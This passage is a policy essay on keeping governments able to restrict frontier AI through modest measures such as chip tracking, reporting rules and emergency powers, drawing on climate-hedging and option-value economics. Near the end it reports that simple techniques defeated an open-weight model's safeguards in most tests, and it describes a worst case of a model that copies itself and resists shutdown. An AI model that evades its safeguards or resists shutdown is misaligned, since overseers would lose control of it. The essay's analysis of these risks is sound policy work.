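# Keeping the option to restrict frontier AI: modest present measures as a hedge

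## How early abatement hedges climate risk, and what the AI counterpart would be

Governments may or may not one day decide to restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. The cost of a restriction would depend partly on whether they already have records of who trains large models, staff who can test them, and laws that allow an order to stop. A government's restrictive option is its practical ability to limit AI development or use later, should it decide to. The case for keeping that option without using it has a precedent in climate economics. In the 1990s and 2000s, several economists argued that modest early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions make drastic later cuts cheaper, if drastic cuts prove necessary.

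Both are arguments for hedging, which means giving up a limited amount now to reduce the loss if something bad happens. A farmer hedges by selling half the harvest in advance at a fixed price. The farmer gives up some profit if prices then rise, but the farm survives if they collapse.

### The planner's problem

Climate planners have to act before they know how strict the final target will be. *The Greenhouse Debate* (Manne and Richels, 1995) describes their task as balancing the risks of waiting against those of premature action. Suppose a planner sets a carbon tax today, a charge on each ton of carbon in the fuel people burn, and expects governments to settle on a ceiling for warming some decades later. If the tax is too low and the ceiling turns out to be strict, firms will have built coal plants that they must scrap early, and the remaining cuts will have to be made in fewer years. The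 economy will have paid for unnecessary cuts if the tax is too high and the ceiling turns out to be lax.

The hedge is the tax that minimises expected discounted cost: the average over all the possible targets, weighted by their probability, with later costs counting for less than earlier ones. The calculation starts by working out, for each possible target, the cheapest course for a planner who knew that target from the beginning. It then fixes some early tax, lets the planner adjust freely once the target is known, and records how much worse the result is. That shortfall is the adjustment cost of the tax under that target. In symbols, the planner picks the tax τ that minimises

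Σ pᵢ × [Wᵢ − Wᵢ(τ)]

where pᵢ is the probability of target i, Wᵢ is discounted world output under perfect foresight, and Wᵢ(τ) is discounted output when the early tax was τ.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict target calls for a tax of $30 today and a lax one for no tax, that the two are equally likely, and that the loss from setting the wrong tax grows with the square of the error. If undershooting and overshooting by the same amount cause equal losses, the best tax is $15. If undershooting causes three times the loss, the best tax rises to $22.50, even though the odds are the same. The best hedge therefore depends on the relative losses from the two mistakes as well as on the odds, and it can be a tax that neither target would call for on its own.

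Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a ceiling on its concentration works like a fixed stock of permitted emissions. The economist Harold Hotelling showed that the cheapest way to use up a fixed stock is to let its price rise at the rate of interest, so the planner needs to choose only a starting price. Yohe, Tol and Murphy (2007), in *On Setting Near-term Climate Policy while the Dust Begins to Settle*, applied this rule and proposed starting at roughly $15 per ton. They intended the early price to discourage investment that would lock in high emissions, not to solve the climate problem.

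### What the studies found

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *To hedge or not to hedge against an uncertain climate future* (2004), by the economist Gary Yohe and the climate scientists Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger. They altered DICE, William Nordhaus's simple model of the world economy and climate, so that a tax would begin in 2005 and all uncertainty would end in 2035. They assumed the possible targets were equally likely. The least-cost tax began at $10 per ton of carbon (under $3 per ton of carbon dioxide) and rose to $33 over 30 years.

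They also treated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gas concentrations, as unknown. *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy* (Yohe 2007) lists a 30% probability for the lowest value, 1.5°C, and 13% for values of 7°C to 9°C. In the University of Illinois announcement of the study, Schlesinger warned that 30 years of inaction could make a 3°C target unattainable if sensitivity exceeded 6°C. At lower sensitivities the target would remain feasible, but adjusting to it could cost many times more.

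Yohe (2007), in *Prepared Statement of Gary W. Yohe*, told a US Senate subcommittee that some hedging minimises expected cost even if there is a chance that the climate problem will fix itself. Expected cost is an average taken in advance, so a planner who hedged and then got good news would still have lost a little. Yohe's chapter on monetary policy allows a rough estimate of that loss. In it, a planner aims to stay below 3°C until 2035 and then learns that the limit was unnecessary. The expected gain from policy is still $106 billion, compared with $118 billion for a planner who had never aimed at the limit, so the unneeded precaution costs about $12 billion.

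The same chapter estimates the savings from being able to adjust policy later. Holding concentrations at 550 parts per million (ppm) regardless of what is learned in 2035 has an expected cost of $1.8 trillion and still leaves a more than one-in-three chance of warming above 3°C. A policy that changes in 2035 to keep warming below 3°C costs $0.5 trillion. Most of the saving comes from cases where climate sensitivity turns out to be low and the planner can loosen the policy.

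None of these dollar figures deserves much trust, so the 2004 study is better evidence for how a hedge works than for how large it should be. Füssel, in *Logical and empirical flaws in applications of simple climate-economy models*, examined the study's code and found that it discounted each policy at a rate derived from that policy's own growth. Policies with faster growth were therefore discounted more heavily, which removed most of the difference between policies. Füssel estimated that this made the reported costs wrong by a factor of about 100. Expected output varied by only 0.0004% across all the tax levels in the study. If the flaw had only shrunk all costs in proportion, $10 would still be the cheapest tax. But the study also chose its policies by one measure of welfare and calculated their costs by another, which can change their order, and Füssel could not say whether the $10 result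 would survive a corrected run. Yohe also describes the study's targets as limits on temperature, while Füssel describes them as limits on concentrations.

Eight years earlier, Yohe had been less supportive of early action. In *Near term mitigation policy for global change under uncertainty* (1996), Yohe and Wallace assumed that a concentration limit, somewhere between 550 and 850 ppm, would become known in 2020, and found that the best tax until then was zero or small.

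The assumptions account for the change. The tightest limit that Yohe and Wallace's planner could face was 550 ppm, while the 2004 study costed limits as tight as 450. The later planner also had to wait until 2035 and could then cut the ratio of emissions to output by no more than 1.5% a year, which made it hard to catch up. Discounting probably mattered as well. The 2004 study weighted the welfare of future and living people equally. *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach* (Yohe, 1997), a follow-up to the 1996 work, discounted for impatience at 3% a year on top of economic growth, which makes costs in 2040 look small.

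Still, the two answers are closer than they sound, since "zero or small" and "$10" are both modest taxes. The 1997 paper reports that keeping concentrations below about 540 ppm on the median emissions path would have required a tax of $8.98 even if everyone had known the target for certain. A planner who thought 550 ppm was only the strictest of several possible targets would naturally choose a lower tax.

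Changing the kind of target affects the answer much more. Yohe kept the emissions paths from the work with Wallace, and 2020 as the date by which policy could adjust, but limited the rate of warming as well as the amount. Both possible targets capped warming at 0.2°C per decade, but the stricter one required the rate to start falling much sooner. On the median path, the stricter target needed a tax of $40 in 1997 and had a discounted cost of $17 trillion, compared with about $2 trillion for the looser one. Even so, it was best to start on the strict path as long as the chance of needing it exceeded roughly 11%. Yohe attributed this to the rate limit, which binds early and leaves no room to catch up. But the strict path also held concentrations below 440 ppm, a far tighter limit than any Yohe and Wallace had considered, so the rate limit may not fully explain the result.

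A small chance of disaster, without a speed limit, had a milder effect. Yohe (1996), in *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change*, added the possibility that the climate was unusually sensitive and the damage unusually severe. The efficient carbon price roughly doubled, reaching as much as $18 per ton by 2020 on the median path, but the increase was small in dollars.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to do less. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that a policymaker who does not know how strongly a tool works should use less of it, because larger doses make the outcome less predictable. In the version that Yohe reproduces, the best dose is the one that would be best if the tool's effect were known, divided by 1 + σ²/μ², where μ is the tool's average effect and σ is the standard deviation of that effect. If σ is half of μ, the policymaker should apply 80%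 of the full dose; if they are equal, half. Yohe notes two circumstances that favor doing more, which are a threshold beyond which losses mount quickly and the prospect that the tool will stop working, as when interest rates are already so low that cutting them does little. Under Alan Greenspan, the US Federal Reserve acted to guard against falling prices even though most forecasts did not predict them.

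### From carbon to frontier AI

Applying this reasoning to AI requires a few terms. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the process of setting those weights. The developer's computers feed the model enormous quantities of text and other data, or give it tasks to attempt, and adjust the weights slightly after each step to improve the outputs. Training compute is the total number of operations, such as single additions and multiplications, that this process takes. Training a frontier model can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months.

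Running the model means using the finished weights. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, although serving millions of users takes a great deal in total. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and copying them is no harder than copying any other very large file. A government that wanted to restrict frontier AI could therefore act on the chips, the training, the release of the weights or the services that run the model for customers. Each of these requires information or powers that the government may currently lack.

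The candidate measures would supply those things:

- Reporting rules would oblige developers to tell a government how much computing power they use, which models they build with it and what goes wrong.
- Chip tracking would record who holds the specialised chips, perhaps with location verification, a technical check of roughly where a chip physically is.
- Evaluation capacity consists of the staff, secure computers and tests with which a government can find out for itself what a model is able to do.
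- Licensing capacity is an office with the skills and procedures to grant or refuse permission to train or release a model, whether or not the law yet requires permission.
- Emergency powers would give officials legal authority to halt training or use at short notice, with an agreed procedure for deciding when.

Governments face a similar problem with frontier AI to the climate planner's. They must choose before they know how dangerous it will be, and some restrictions may no longer be possible by the time they find out. They could restrict too much or too little, and one mistake may be far worse than the other. The climate figures do not apply to AI, since the $10 came from assumptions about the cost of replacing fossil fuels.

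Early climate policy also differs in that a modest carbon tax is a smaller version of the final remedy. If the target proves strict, governments raise the same tax, and they have less left to cut because of the carbon already kept in the ground. If they never raise it, the world is still slightly cooler than it would have been. *Economics Professor Concerned with the Climate* (Wesleyan University, 2005) explains hedging as doing something that reduces the likelihood of an unpleasant outcome, and early abatement does that.

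Unlike early abatement, most of the AI measures do not reduce how much governments would have to do later. A register of chips does not slow any training runs, and a licensing office with no licences to issue does not keep any models off the market. If governments later conclude that they must stop training above a certain size, they will have to stop just as much of it as they would have without the register, but they will be able to act faster and target the restrictions better. This benefit is close to what economists call quasi-option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. It depends on a later government being willing to impose restrictions, whereas early abatement does some modest good even if later governments lose interest.

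Preparation does less harm than early abatement if the risk proves smaller than feared. A carbon tax that turns out to be too high will have reduced economic output for decades, whereas an unnecessary chip register will have required salaries, paperwork and some loss of commercial privacy while developers went on building models. Some preparation also reduces risk directly. If a government tester finds a dangerous fault in a model before release, the developer can repair it, which lowers the risk at once without any restriction.

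## What it costs to keep an option, to use it and to lose it

Keeping the option means paying every year for something like a chip register or a licensing office, even if the government never restricts AI. The cost of using it is what a restriction would cost at the time the government imposed it, including the effects of delay and error. The government loses the option once it can no longer impose the restriction at a bearable cost. When deciding whether to adopt a measure, it has to weigh the cost of keeping the option, the cost of using it and the possibility of losing it against each other. Economists have worked on similar problems since the 1970s, mostly using forests, lakes and factories as examples.

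### Two ways to value an open choice

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues keeping a choice open. An analyst who compares the average returns from farming a forest and from preserving it overlooks a difference between the two choices. People can still clear a preserved forest for farmland later, when they know more about what it contains, but they cannot bring back the original forest once they have cleared it. The gain from that later knowledge is the quasi-option value.

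A second measure came from the study of business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), Robert Pindyck pointed out that firms usually cannot recover what they spend on a project but can delay spending it. He and Avinash Dixit later developed this into what economists now call the Dixit-Pindyck option value.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares the two measures using a project that costs 1 and will turn out to pay either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Nobody can undo the project after starting it. Anyone who waits one period will learn the payoff first, but a gain next period counts for less than the same gain now. If it counts for 90% as much, the possible plans have these expected values:

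- Starting now is worth 1, which is half of 4 minus the cost of 1.
- Waiting, learning the payoff and starting only if it is 4 is worth 1.35, which is half of (4 − 1) × 0.9.
- Waiting, learning nothing and starting anyway is worth 0.9.

The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one has kept the choice open. It equals the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, here 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the net value of keeping the choice open when one will learn. It equals the value of the best plan for someone who can wait minus that of the best plan for someone who must decide now or never, here 1.35 − 1 = 0.35.

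The difference matters more when people are impatient. If a gain next period counts for only 60% as much as a gain now, waiting to learn is worth 0.9, and starting now is better. The Dixit-Pindyck value falls to zero because nobody would choose to wait. The quasi-option value is still 0.3, since anyone who had waited would benefit from learning. A positive quasi-option value is not enough to show that waiting is right.

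The two measures sometimes coincide. If the good payoff is 2 instead of 4, starting without knowing the payoff is worth nothing in either period, and both measures equal 0.45 at the original discount. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the measures are equivalent in general. Mensink and Requate (2003) rejected this in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. Fisher subtracted the value of one best plan from that of another and cancelled the first-period payoffs, which is valid only if waiting is the best plan both with and without learning. The cancellation is therefore invalid in Traeger's main example, where someone who expects to learn nothing should start now.

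The benefit of most of the AI measures is closer to the quasi-option value, which doesn't include the cost of keeping the choice open. A test of the measures therefore has to subtract that cost.

An option has no value unless its holder is able and willing to use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal for the conditions: a credible right, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful decision still to come. A government with a chip register but no legal power to halt training does not yet have the option to restrict frontier AI.

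### Sunk costs and irreversible damage

Option theory can support either side of an argument about AI. *The value of waiting*, from the US think tank AEI, uses it to argue for holding off on AI bills. *Radical Optionality* proposes building up the government's regulatory capacity now while avoiding overregulation. The two sides emphasise different things that a government cannot undo.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two irreversibilities that affect when to adopt a policy. Sunk costs, such as the equipment that power stations must install to clean their smoke, favour waiting, because nobody can recover the money if the problem turns out to be minor. But pollution can do lasting damage, which favours acting before the pollution builds up.

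Pindyck illustrates this with a policy that costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the government will learn whether that damage will be $10 or $30 from then on, with equal probability. The pollutant decays by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy at once, since it prevents damage worth $2.5 billion.

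But the government can do slightly better by waiting. Delay saves an expected $1.33 billion in policy costs, because the government pays later and may never need to pay at all. It adds an expected $1.243 billion in damage, so waiting wins by $87 million. Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result:

- If the pollutant decays by only 1% a year, acting now wins by $162 million. (Slower decay also increases the total damage, so permanence does not explain the whole change.)
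- If the government could recover 90% of the policy's cost by reversing it after ten years, acting now wins by $98 million.

More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this model. If the later damage will be either $0 or $40 per ton, with the same average as before, waiting is better by $506 million. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle": with the average fixed, only the good outcome affects the decision, because if the news is bad, the government will have the policy in place after ten years whether it acted early or waited. In a second version of the model, the government can adopt the policy at any time. Under Pindyck's main assumptions about uncertainty, adoption is then worthwhile only if the benefits are more than twice the costs.

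The good news principle holds only if the policy will still be available at the same price ten years later, which may not be true for AI. Nobody can reliably recall model weights once people have copied them, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that inaction will spread AI hardware and make it harder to track. If waiting can make a restriction impossible, the severity of the bad outcome matters to the decision again.

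Restricting frontier AI would have large sunk costs, such as abandoned training runs and idle data centres. Preparing to restrict it has much smaller ones. Pindyck notes that a government can recover part of a policy's cost if that cost is a stream of payments it can stop. Most of the cost of a chip register is salaries, so starting early is easier to justify. But Sims counts political inflexibility alongside sunk costs in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, which starts from the existing result that the two together often outweigh the irreversibility of damage. If a government would never close the office that runs the register, it should treat the office's future budget as largely sunk.

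### When an option lapses

*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) offers a way to define the last useful moment to act. One of its examples is a polluted lake. As the trout decline, another species may replace them, and the trout may then never return even if the water becomes clean. Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if a government that doesn't act during it expects that acting later would never be worthwhile, whatever it might learn. During a critical period, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for action, because information that arrives afterwards cannot change the decision.

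They stress that the relevant irreversibility is economic. A town could physically turn a lakeside steel mill into a bowling alley, but building the mill is irreversible in this sense if the conversion would never be worth the cost. Similarly, officials might be physically able to search every data centre in a country for copies of a dangerous model, but they have lost the option to restrict it if the search would do more harm than the model.

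Fisher and Hanemann find that if there is still time to act after the present period, the prospect of learning may strengthen or weaken the case for acting now. Preparation has an earlier deadline than restriction because a capacity takes time to build before anyone can use it. If a tracking system takes three years to build and will be useless after 2032, the government has to begin by 2029, even if it expects to learn nothing decisive before 2031.

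The case for control also depends on where new information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann assume that it arrives regardless of what the government does, but note that the case is weaker if people learn about the harm by letting the activity continue. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) likewise argues that faster AI adoption is generally better if regulators learn about harms from real-world use.

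The model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. A firm can scale a technology up but never back down, and it may not bear all the harm it causes. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm knows or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. By slowing growth, the cap keeps open the possibility of stopping later.

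A speed limit is already a restriction, so it gives up some of AI's benefits and some of what people would learn from using it. A reporting rule avoids most of that loss because people keep using the models, and the reports help the government learn more from their experience.

### One test for every measure

The following formula applies the same test to each candidate measure. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented.

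V = p × u × [min(D, Ku) − min(D, Kp)] + b − c − m

V is the net value of the measure. The other terms are:

- p, the chance that events call for the restriction;
- u, the chance that the government then imposes it;
- D, the harm without the restriction;
- Ku and Kp, the cost to use for an unprepared and a prepared government;
- b, the measure's other benefits;
- c, its cost to keep;
- m, the expected cost of misuse, such as officials using a chip register to punish a company they dislike.

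All the amounts cover the same period and are in today's money. The term in brackets is what the government saves by having prepared. A sensible government would not pay more for a restriction than the harm it prevents, so its loss is the smaller of the two amounts, written as "min". If the government fails to act, it suffers D whether or not it prepared. It therefore makes the saving only if the restriction is necessary and it imposes the restriction, which has probability p × u.

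Suppose p = 0.1, u = 0.5, D = 1,000, Ku = 500 and Kp = 200. Preparation saves Ku − Kp = 300 if the government uses it. The chance of that is pu = 5%, so the expected saving is 15. With b = 4, c = 10 and m = 3, the measure's net cost before that saving is c + m − b = 9, so V = 15 − 9 = 6. The measure breaks even at p = 0.06.

| Case | Saving if used | V | Break-even p |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Worked example | 300 | 6 | 6% |
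| Unprepared restriction is impossible (Ku above D) | 800 | 31 | 2.25% |
| Other benefits rise to 13 | 300 | 15 | Pays even at p = 0 |
| Even prepared restriction costs too much (Ku and Kp above D) | 0 | −9 | Never pays |

Preparation is worth most when an unprepared government could not act at all. If b is at least 13, it covers both the cost to keep and the expected misuse, so the measure would be worth having even with no chance of needing the restriction, which economists call a no-regret measure. If Kp is also greater than D, the option has lapsed and preparation adds nothing.

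The expected saving of 15 is the difference between two quasi-option values. Without learning more, neither government in the worked example would restrict AI, since even the prepared one would pay 200 to avoid an expected harm of 100. Learning allows a government to pay only when the restriction is necessary, which is worth 40 to the prepared government and 25 to the unprepared one. An analyst should therefore not add a separate option value to V. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives a similar warning about environmental projects, because quasi-option value is the gain from making better decisions, not a further benefit of a forest or lake.

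The formula assumes that preparation does not change u, but preparation might raise or lower it. An agreed emergency procedure might make ministers more willing to act. If it raised u from 0.5 to 0.6, V would rise from 6 to 14, a bigger gain than halving the prepared cost to 100 would bring. But a register might convince ministers that they had already dealt with the problem. If u fell to 0.4, V would be −2, and the government would be better off without the measure.

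A larger harm does not always make the option more valuable. In the worked example, V would still be 6 if D were a million, because an unprepared government could prevent the harm for 500. If unprepared restriction is impossible, however, a D of a million reduces the break-even p to about 0.002%. Almost any measure would then pass the test, and the whole argument would depend on the claim that the government could not act without preparing. Anyone who uses the test to justify a measure by citing a possible catastrophe should have good evidence for that claim.

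### What the test leaves out

Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate p. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the speaker acknowledges that such uncertainty makes expected values hard to apply to catastrophic risks, but argues against abandoning cost-benefit analysis because it offers a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss.

A break-even figure helps because the government only has to judge whether p is above or below it. *Towards modelling cost and risks of infrequent events* (2013) reports, in a review of work on cargo screening, that security analysts have used the method for terrorist attacks. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider it for AI rules. They also suggest treating regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon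 as evidence arrives, which would mean repeating the break-even test as estimates of p change.

The formula also depends on u, the probability that the government would act, which is as unknown as p. In the worked example, the measure is worthwhile if p × u is more than 3%, so someone who puts u at only 10% would need p to exceed 30%. Two people could agree completely about the danger from AI and still disagree about the measure because one of them thinks the government is less likely to act.

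The test also assesses each measure on its own, although many work only in combination. Suppose the package in the worked example consists of a chip register and an emergency power, each responsible for half of b, c and m. Officials with only the register would know where the chips are but could not order anyone to switch them off, and officials with only the power would not know whom to order. If either measure alone reduced the cost to use from 500 to 450, its expected saving would be 2.5 and its net cost 4.5, so it would fail the test. Together they reduce that cost to 200 and pass. Conversely, two measures that do the same job, such as two ways of finding large data centres, might each pass alone even though the second adds almost nothing once the government has the first. A government should therefore compare packages and check what each measure adds to the rest.

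Finally, V adds up costs and benefits that fall on different people. AI developers would fill in the reports and taxpayers would pay the inspectors, while the main benefit would go to people whom a dangerous model might have harmed, many of them in other countries. Suppose one country would bear all the costs in the worked example but suffer only 5% of the harm, or 50. Its government would not pay even 200 to prevent a loss of 50, so for that country preparation saves nothing and V is −9, although V for the world as a whole is still 6.

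## How governments could lose the ability to restrict AI

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes fifteen ways governments could lose the option to restrict AI. It rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to frontier AI development, and he co-wrote MIRI's proposal for one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also says that the default course is highly likely to end in catastrophe. Barnett's mechanisms don't depend on that view, but it helps explain why he asks whether governments could still impose a very demanding restriction.

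### The restriction Barnett has in mind

Barnett assumes an international ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. Governments would move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips went only there. Monitoring devices would check that nobody used the chips for banned training. Governments would also restrict research that undermined the limit, and verify one another's compliance through inspections. People could keep using existing models.

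The ban targets training because training is easier to detect than running a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors therefore have to look for very small clusters. Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either.

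Barnett grants that governments that accept much less certainty need much less of this infrastructure, for example by relying on legal liability or on companies reporting their own safety results. A court can make a developer pay damages without knowing where every chip is. Many of the fifteen pathways would therefore end the chance of a verified international limit but leave weaker domestic rules in place. However, Barnett also argues that slowing or steering AI with high assurance takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it.

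### Chips in untracked hands and training across many sites

Governments could lose track of chips because smugglers leave no ordinary sales records, states that expect a ban may stockpile chips, and armed forces may refuse to admit inspectors. Even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden stock.

Ownership of AI computing power is still concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures don't show where the chips are, because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, companies often build data centres abroad. Its estimates for China also leave out smuggled chips.

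Governments could track 99% of the world's AI computing power and still miss enough to train a frontier model. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. One percent of 15 million is 150,000, which is more than Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model.

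The owners of those missing chips might not need to gather them in one place. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so developers keep them close together with very fast connections. Distributed training lets each site work alone for many steps and send updates occasionally. Barnett points out that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods, and that one group trained a model with 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) over the internet. With good enough methods, a developer could spread a banned training run over clusters that were each small enough to be legal.

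Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. These steps would make the restriction more intrusive, and a skilled operator might disguise the traffic.

New chips are easier to track than those already sold because a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. These factories depend on a few suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

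The monitoring devices might also fail, or rival states might not trust them. As a last resort, governments could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. But the restriction would then require people to give up far more, because they would lose the use of existing models as well.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If that amount falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln F / ln r years to fall by a factor of F.

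Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and governments cannot reliably find clusters of 100. The option to stop that training lapses once the requirement has fallen a thousandfold. Now suppose better tracking lets governments find clusters of ten. The requirement then has to fall ten times further, which delays the lapse. Barnett cites estimates of the annual gain that run from 3 to 60 times:

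| Annual efficiency gain | Time until 100 chips are enough | Extra time from finding clusters of ten |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 1 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 7 months |

The chip numbers are invented, and the calculation does not account for faster chips, which would shorten all of these times. The calculation shows why a modest hedge may preserve the option to restrict AI only for a while. The same tenfold improvement in tracking adds two years at the slow end of the range and seven months at the fast end.

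The true rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which found gains of 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages them. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any successor would look like a great advance. The post forecast a lower rate for the following year, about 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

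In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including text that stronger models produce. An early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from and took 3% of the compute. This method requires a stronger model, so it would help latecomers copy a dangerous model more than it would help anyone build the first one. Rates based on how fast developers catch up to existing models may therefore overstate how fast a ban would weaken before a dangerous model exists.

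Small clusters may also gain less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale. In one comparison, which Ho reproduces, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one when trained with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, someone training in secret on a few hundred chips would benefit less than the headline rates of progress suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶.

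Slowing algorithmic progress would require limits on research, which Barnett treats as part of the restriction itself. He thinks governments would need some of these limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Officials might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is feasible while few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and interviews would achieve little once AI systems could do the research.

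Two related developments are more speculative. Someone might discover a far more efficient way to build AI, which would make limits on training compute useless. Or developers might get dangerous capabilities from permitted models by running them for longer on each problem. Governments would then have to monitor use as well as training, although long runs may need large clusters, which governments would already be watching.

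### Weights that nobody can recall

Barnett rates creating a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, even if its developer never releases it. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves further copies along the way. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so. By Barnett's account, eight of the other fourteen pathways could lead directly to training such a model, so a government that guards against only one or two pathways may gain little.

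AI becomes harder to restrict if a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

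Other measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models are similar. Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability at four months in the first part of 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to a closed model from the previous December. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) reported a gap of six to seven months in hacking skills. In 2025, Epoch AI had found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

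GLM-5.3 shows how little time one company can gain by restricting access to its model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish, and limited access to trusted defenders. In August the Chinese company Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights two weeks later and that the model needs at least 217 gigabytes to run, which is too much for most home computers but for few companies.

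Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that GLM-5.3 is still somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn public fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

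GLM-5.3 may fall well short of Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous, but no government can now withdraw it. Defenders had less than five months between Anthropic's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If a future model were far more dangerous, a government that began building its powers to restrict AI when the first closed version appeared might have only a few months to finish.

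Barnett's worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain computers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. He cites a RAND report that considers high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown as responses, and notes that even these might fail.

### Dependence, lobbying and rival states

A restriction that is technically possible may still be politically infeasible. As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, voters will notice what a restriction takes away more than the danger it prevents. Investors are also counting on further progress, and Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Barnett's plan would reduce the disruption by letting people keep the models they already use, but it would not protect investments that only pay off if models improve.

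AI companies will probably lobby against restrictions as they grow richer, and may use their own models to influence public opinion. Barnett rates company influence as reversible but dependence as difficult to reverse. Public support for restrictions could instead grow if AI destroys jobs or criminals misuse it.

An international limit would need both China and the United States to take part. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Barnett thinks two dominant powers could still reach an agreement and bring in their allies, which would become harder if more countries built frontier models, and harder still if the two went to war. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Governments would also have to convince one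 another that they would detect and punish violations.

### What modest measures can slow

The table combines Barnett's grades with a judgement about what a government could do in advance while leaving developers free to train and release models.

| Pathway | Barnett's grade | What modest measures could do |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult | Slow it by tracking chips and catching smugglers |
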